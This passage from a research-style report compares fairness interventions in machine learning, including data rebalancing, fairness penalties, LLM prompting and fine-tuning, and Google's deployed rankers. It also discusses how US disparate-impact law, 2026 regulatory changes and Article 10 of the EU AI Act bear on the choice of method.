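With linear probing, no method improved the equalised odds score. With LoRA, the adversarial method LAFTR had the fairest error rates and the smallest AUC gap, but the gap shrank mainly because women's AUC fell by 3.2 points, and men's AUC fell too. Resampling hardly changed the gap but raised AUC for both sexes. A hospital that wants equal error rates would therefore prefer LAFTR, while one that wants the best diagnosis for its worst-served group would prefer resampling.

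The small AUC gaps are partly an artefact of averaging. They match the difference between the two columns of averages, so a lead for women on one dataset can cancel a lead for men on another. *FairMedFM* reports such opposite leads on two of the three datasets, and an average AUC gap above 5 points in its wider tests. The table also has no measure of how much results vary between runs.

### Language models against conventional methods on tables

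Developers can also write out a table row as a sentence and ask a language model for a prediction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with conventional fairness methods in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. They used Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, with two protected attributes for each dataset.

The researchers ran eight conventional fairness methods with logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Three of the methods changed the data, one used an adversary, two used post-processing, and two combined several models. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini make predictions from prompts with 16 examples, which they chose in eight ways meant to improve fairness.

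On average, the conventional methods' gaps were 48% smaller for demographic parity and 60% smaller for equality of opportunity, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 performance comparisons. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-Max-Thinking on the Adult data didn't change the conclusion, although stronger models have come out since.

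Earlier papers had reported better results for prompting, which Li and colleagues trace to test sets with equal numbers of every combination of group and label. When they switched from such a set to a natural sample of Adult, the average demographic parity gap between men and women rose from 7.4 points to 16.2. A change in label rates usually has this effect, and the balanced set makes those rates equal across groups. The equality of opportunity gap barely changed for sex, as expected, but for race it rose from 9.0 points to 17.2. That rise may be noise, because a natural sample of 512 people contains very few high earners who aren't white.

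The prompts used only 16 examples, so Li and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the full training data, with and without the three data interventions: correlation tuning, LTDD (much like the correlation remover) and FairMask (which adjusts people's recorded group using another model's estimate).

This study is rare in testing the same data interventions on both conventional models and a large language model. The table gives demographic parity gaps in percentage points, first the average for the four conventional learners, then the gap for GPT-4o-mini. The last column averages the published results for all six tasks.

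| Data intervention | Adult, sex | COMPAS, race | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 / 16.8 | 28.7 / 43.2 | 15.4 / 16.5 |
| Correlation tuning | 13.3 / 16.1 | 8.0 / 11.7 | 6.1 / 7.9 |
| LTDD | 13.3 / 1.7 | 9.7 / 8.7 | 6.7 / 5.1 |
| FairMask | 17.6 / 13.3 | 19.2 / 20.9 | 11.1 / 10.3 |

On average, the interventions worked about as well on the language model, GPT-4o-mini, as on the conventional models, but individual results carried over less reliably. On the Adult dataset, correlation tuning had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. LTDD nearly closed the gap, but it reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 78.7%, not much better than predicting a low income for everyone. It reduced the conventional models' accuracy by only half a percentage point.

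Fine-tuned language models had smaller average gaps than the conventional methods in 11 of 18 comparisons, but none of the differences was significant. Fine-tuning took about an hour and cost about $8 for each task and method. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model with a fairness term.

### Fairness terms and balanced data in current language models

Few experiments compare a fairness term with balanced data in fine-tuning a current language model. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) lists earlier uses of both approaches, but mostly on small open models such as BERT and GPT-2, and in separate papers. A sound test would fine-tune the same model on the same records with each intervention, tune both interventions equally, and compare their fairness gaps at the same accuracy.

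*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) tested weights on the training data intended to break the link between particular words and labels. The paper fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reweighted data and still found strong evidence of the link on two datasets, though weaker than before. It did not study demographic groups.

Among studies of the training objective, *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) examines whether image generators and a language model produce output of equal quality for each group. Balancing the groups' training losses didn't consistently reduce the disparity. Only minimising the loss of the worst-off group did, though this usually lowered quality somewhat for the best-served group and only partly reduced the disparity for text.

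Many developers can't add a term to a language model's training objective because the provider keeps the weights private. Xian and colleagues instead train a small classifier on the model's answers. For the income task, they ask the model how likely each combination of income and race is for a given person, and use those probabilities as features. A developer can then apply the reductions method or MinDiff to the small classifier. This worked with GPT-4o as well as open Llama and Gemma models, and the classifier doesn't need the person's race as an input once it is trained.

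When labelled data was scarce, it also did better than the same fairness methods applied to the original table. This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, who asked the language model to make the fair decision itself and gave the conventional methods the full training set.

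## Evidence from deployed systems and what the law asks for

In 2019 Google published two accounts of adding a fairness penalty to the training objective of systems already serving users. They show how the penalty performed in practice but omit important details. For lenders, the choice of method also depends on the law, which affects what they must measure and whether they may use people's race or sex.

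### Fairness penalties in Google's live systems

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, studied a neural network that ranks items for each user. They suspected that it ranked one group, about 0.2% of all items, too low. To measure this, they ran a randomised experiment on a small share of live requests. The system picked two relevant items at random, showed them in second and third place in random order, and recorded any click. A fair ranker should place the clicked item above the other equally often, whichever group the clicked item belongs to.

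In pairs of one item from the group and one from outside it, the existing ranker was 35.6% more likely to put the clicked item first when that item came from outside the group. For example, if it put clicked group items first in 50% of such pairs, it would have put clicked items from outside the group first in 68%.

The penalty was the correlation between the clicked item's group and its lead in score over the other item. This is a version of the linear relaxation that left a large true gap on CelebA, but it worked much better here. On pairs held out from training, the advantage fell from 35.6% to 2.6%. The penalty applied only to pairs of items from different groups. In pairs from the same group, the advantage rose slightly, from 14.9% to 16.7%.

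Part of the improvement came from ranking items outside the group less accurately. The new ranker also put group items first more often than users preferred them, which Beutel and colleagues considered a reasonable trade-off. Overall user engagement stayed about the same in most of the live experiments, but this is weak evidence that the penalty had no downside, because a change affecting 0.2% of items might not show up in the total.

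Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation penalty with a penalty on the distance between score distributions, which MinDiff now uses. In a production recommender, the correlation penalty had reduced the total gap in ranking accuracy by 60%. The new penalty removed 65% of the remaining gap, bringing the reduction to 86%. Live tests again showed no effect on overall performance.

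Their other system was a classifier that flags undesirable items. With the correlation penalty, its false positive rate was 5.22 times as high for the protected group as for the majority. The new penalty lowered this ratio to 2.82, which is still a large disparity. Prost and colleagues don't report the ratio without any penalty.

Neither paper names the products or the groups, or reports how long the live tests ran, so outsiders can't tell whether the gaps stayed closed. The ranker that Beutel and colleagues studied also trained continuously on new interactions, so the penalty could adjust as users and items changed. The continuous training may also have prevented the perfect fit that made MinDiff ineffective in the large networks of Veldanda and colleagues. A lender that trains a model once and uses it for years doesn't get these benefits from new data.

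The papers don't compare the penalties with a data intervention either. Prost and colleagues mention that rebalancing can require collecting more data. Beutel and colleagues did balance the pairs used for the penalty, so that about half had a clicked item from the group. They knew the group for only a small share of items, which ruled out adjusting the rankings by group afterwards.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

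US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means discriminating on purpose or explicitly taking a protected characteristic, such as race, into account. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral policy has an unjustified or avoidable effect on a protected group. A disparate impact case has three steps, which Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, illustrate with a loan:

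1. A rejected applicant shows that approval rates differ between groups.
2. The lender argues that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The applicant can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that serves the need equally well with a smaller difference in approval rates.

The last step compares models on accuracy and on the demographic parity gap, and both depend on the data used to measure them. Repayment takes years to observe, and nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A court would therefore have to measure accuracy on the lender's original data, although it could measure approval rates on later applicants.

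Laufer and colleagues show how easily a useless model could pass such a test. Suppose a rule approves every past borrower who repaid, rejects every past borrower who defaulted and approves every later applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no gap on the second. No court would accept this rule, but a flexible model that has memorised its training data can behave similarly in a way that is harder to notice.

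Laufer and colleagues propose that an alternative model should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap between groups. For two models of the same class, comparing them on representative data is a good guide to how they will perform. If an applicant proposes a complex neural network in place of a lender's logistic regression, the court also has to judge whether the network has overfitted. Under their proposal, the lender's past conduct would be judged only on data it had before launch, but later data can still help to decide which model it should use from now on.

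Laufer and colleagues show that a fairer model of equal quality is seldom mathematically impossible, though a lender might claim otherwise. They measure quality as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ sets the relative cost of false positives. With λ = 1, approving all 400 repayers and 100 of group B's defaulters among the 1,000 loan applicants gives both groups an approval rate of 50% and a quality of 0.83. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has a quality of only 0.6, so a better rule with no gap in approval rates exists in theory. It may still be impossible to find one using only the applicants' features.

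Laufer and colleagues tested what a practical search can achieve by training 10,000 versions of each model, changing only the random seed or the random sample of training records. They repeatedly drew up to 100 versions as candidates, chose the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and measured its gap on separate test data. The table compares the chosen candidate with the average candidate. The last column shows how often the chosen candidate was also the fairest on the test data.

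| Dataset, model and search | Change in gap | Change in quality | Fairest on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| German Credit, decision tree, new samples | −0.2 points | −0.001 | 1.1% |
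| German Credit, logistic regression, new samples | −1.4 points | −0.006 | 1.8% |
| German Credit, random forest, new samples | −0.6 points | +0.003 | 1.3% |
| German Credit, random forest, new seeds | +0.2 points | −0.003 | 0.4% |

The smaller gaps on Adult persisted on new data, but none of the changes on German Credit was significant. The search on German Credit did little better than a random guess, which would find the fairest of 100 candidates 1% of the time. The dataset is small, and its gap was small to begin with. A firm searching in good faith can therefore reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this.

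The test data came from the same population as the training data, so the results are less reassuring for a lender moving to a new region. With X-ray models, for example, choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston was not the best way to find one that was fair at other hospitals.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tests statistically whether a better alternative to the existing model exists. An alternative is better if it is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and an improvement in at least one of these respects. The test assumes that there is no such alternative unless the data provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. With few records, this favours the existing model even when a better one exists.

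### US limits on the choice of method

Group thresholds did best in Cruz and Hardt's benchmark, but they use each applicant's group explicitly, so they are the most exposed to a claim of disparate treatment. It is less clear how courts would treat methods such as penalties and reweighing, which use race or sex only in training, or the search by Laufer and colleagues, which uses that information only to compare finished models.

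In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from the main regulation on equal access to credit, effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August, according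 to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

These changes weaken the federal incentive to search for fairer models, but they may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association challenged the CFPB's rule in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law.

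### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit scoring, hiring and medical diagnosis. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must:

- examine training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination;
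- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases;
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors;
- take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate.

The article sets no fairness criterion, maximum gap or method. It seems to favour data interventions, because its duty to mitigate bias is part of its data governance rules, but it doesn't exclude a fairness penalty in the training objective. Some data interventions also fit awkwardly with the article, such as reweighing, which deliberately makes the data less representative of the groups' real repayment rates.

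The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system in use before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting Article 10.

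The amendment also moved the rules on sensitive data to a new Article 4a, which already applies. Sensitive data include race and health, but not sex or age. Organisations that build or use AI systems may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not share the data with others, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

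Data and objective interventions both usually need data on group membership during training, so Article 4a doesn't obviously favour either. But the deletion rule is written as if a developer can finish correcting bias. A developer who has deleted records of people's race would need to collect new ones to check whether a model is still fair after it is retrained or used on another population.

### Rules about datasets and rules about outcomes

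Several of the failures found in experiments arise during training, so a rule about datasets would miss them. A rule about measured outcomes would catch more of these failures, but only if someone measures the model's actual decisions on suitable data.

| Failure | Examining the training data | Measuring outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets a relaxation but has a large true gap | Misses it | Catches it |
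| A perfect fit hides the gap in training | May reveal that a group is small | Catches it on held-out data only |
| Reweighing equalises label rates but not decisions | Misses it if the check covers only label rates | Catches it |
| Fairness fails in a new population | Can reveal known differences from the training data | Catches it if someone measures again there |

Article 10 is most useful for the last failure. A provider that had to consider the geographical setting would have reason to check whether skin photographs from two US states represent patients in Colombia. That check wouldn't show how large the fairness gap would be in Colombia.

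Outcome rules also have weaknesses. A regulator can measure demographic parity in lending much more easily than equality of opportunity, which requires repayment data. Measured gaps are also unreliable when groups are small. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) finds that fixed limits produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

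One such limit is the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a lender's true approval rate is 40% for every group. The rule will still flag a group of 50 applicants by chance about one time in ten. But if two groups of 5,000 have approval rates of 40% and 34%, the rule flags neither, although the difference is about six standard errors. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and indicate the smallest gap an auditor could detect.

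### Whether debiasing is too narrow a target

In their 2021 study *Beyond Debiasing*, Balayn and Gürses object to treating either kind of debiasing as the main answer to discrimination. They argue that EU policy documents were based on the false assumption that a debiased dataset guarantees a non-discriminatory system, and later experiments support them on this point. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, commissioned the study but did not adopt it as its own position.

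Balayn and Gürses object more broadly that even perfect debiasing would leave technology companies to decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. It would also divert attention from whether a system should exist at all. A predictive policing system could have equal error rates and still subject some neighbourhoods to surveillance that their residents have good reason to reject. Balayn and Gürses want independent audits and ways for affected people to contest harmful systems or have them banned. They also call for hard limits on access to sensitive data for debiasing, whereas the 2026 amendment gave more organisations access.

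One reply is that authorities can enforce a measurable technical duty more easily than a general duty to reduce inequality, because an inspector can ask for a model's error rates in each group and check them. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also obtain a system's documentation through market regulators, which could help them bring cases on wider grounds.

This argument is stronger for a rule with a defined measure than for Article 10, which leaves terms such as "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate measures" open to interpretation. Technical standards are supposed to make these duties more precise, but by October 2026 Europe's standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Until the others are published, providers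 will have to make many of these judgements themselves, an outcome Balayn and Gürses wanted regulators to avoid.
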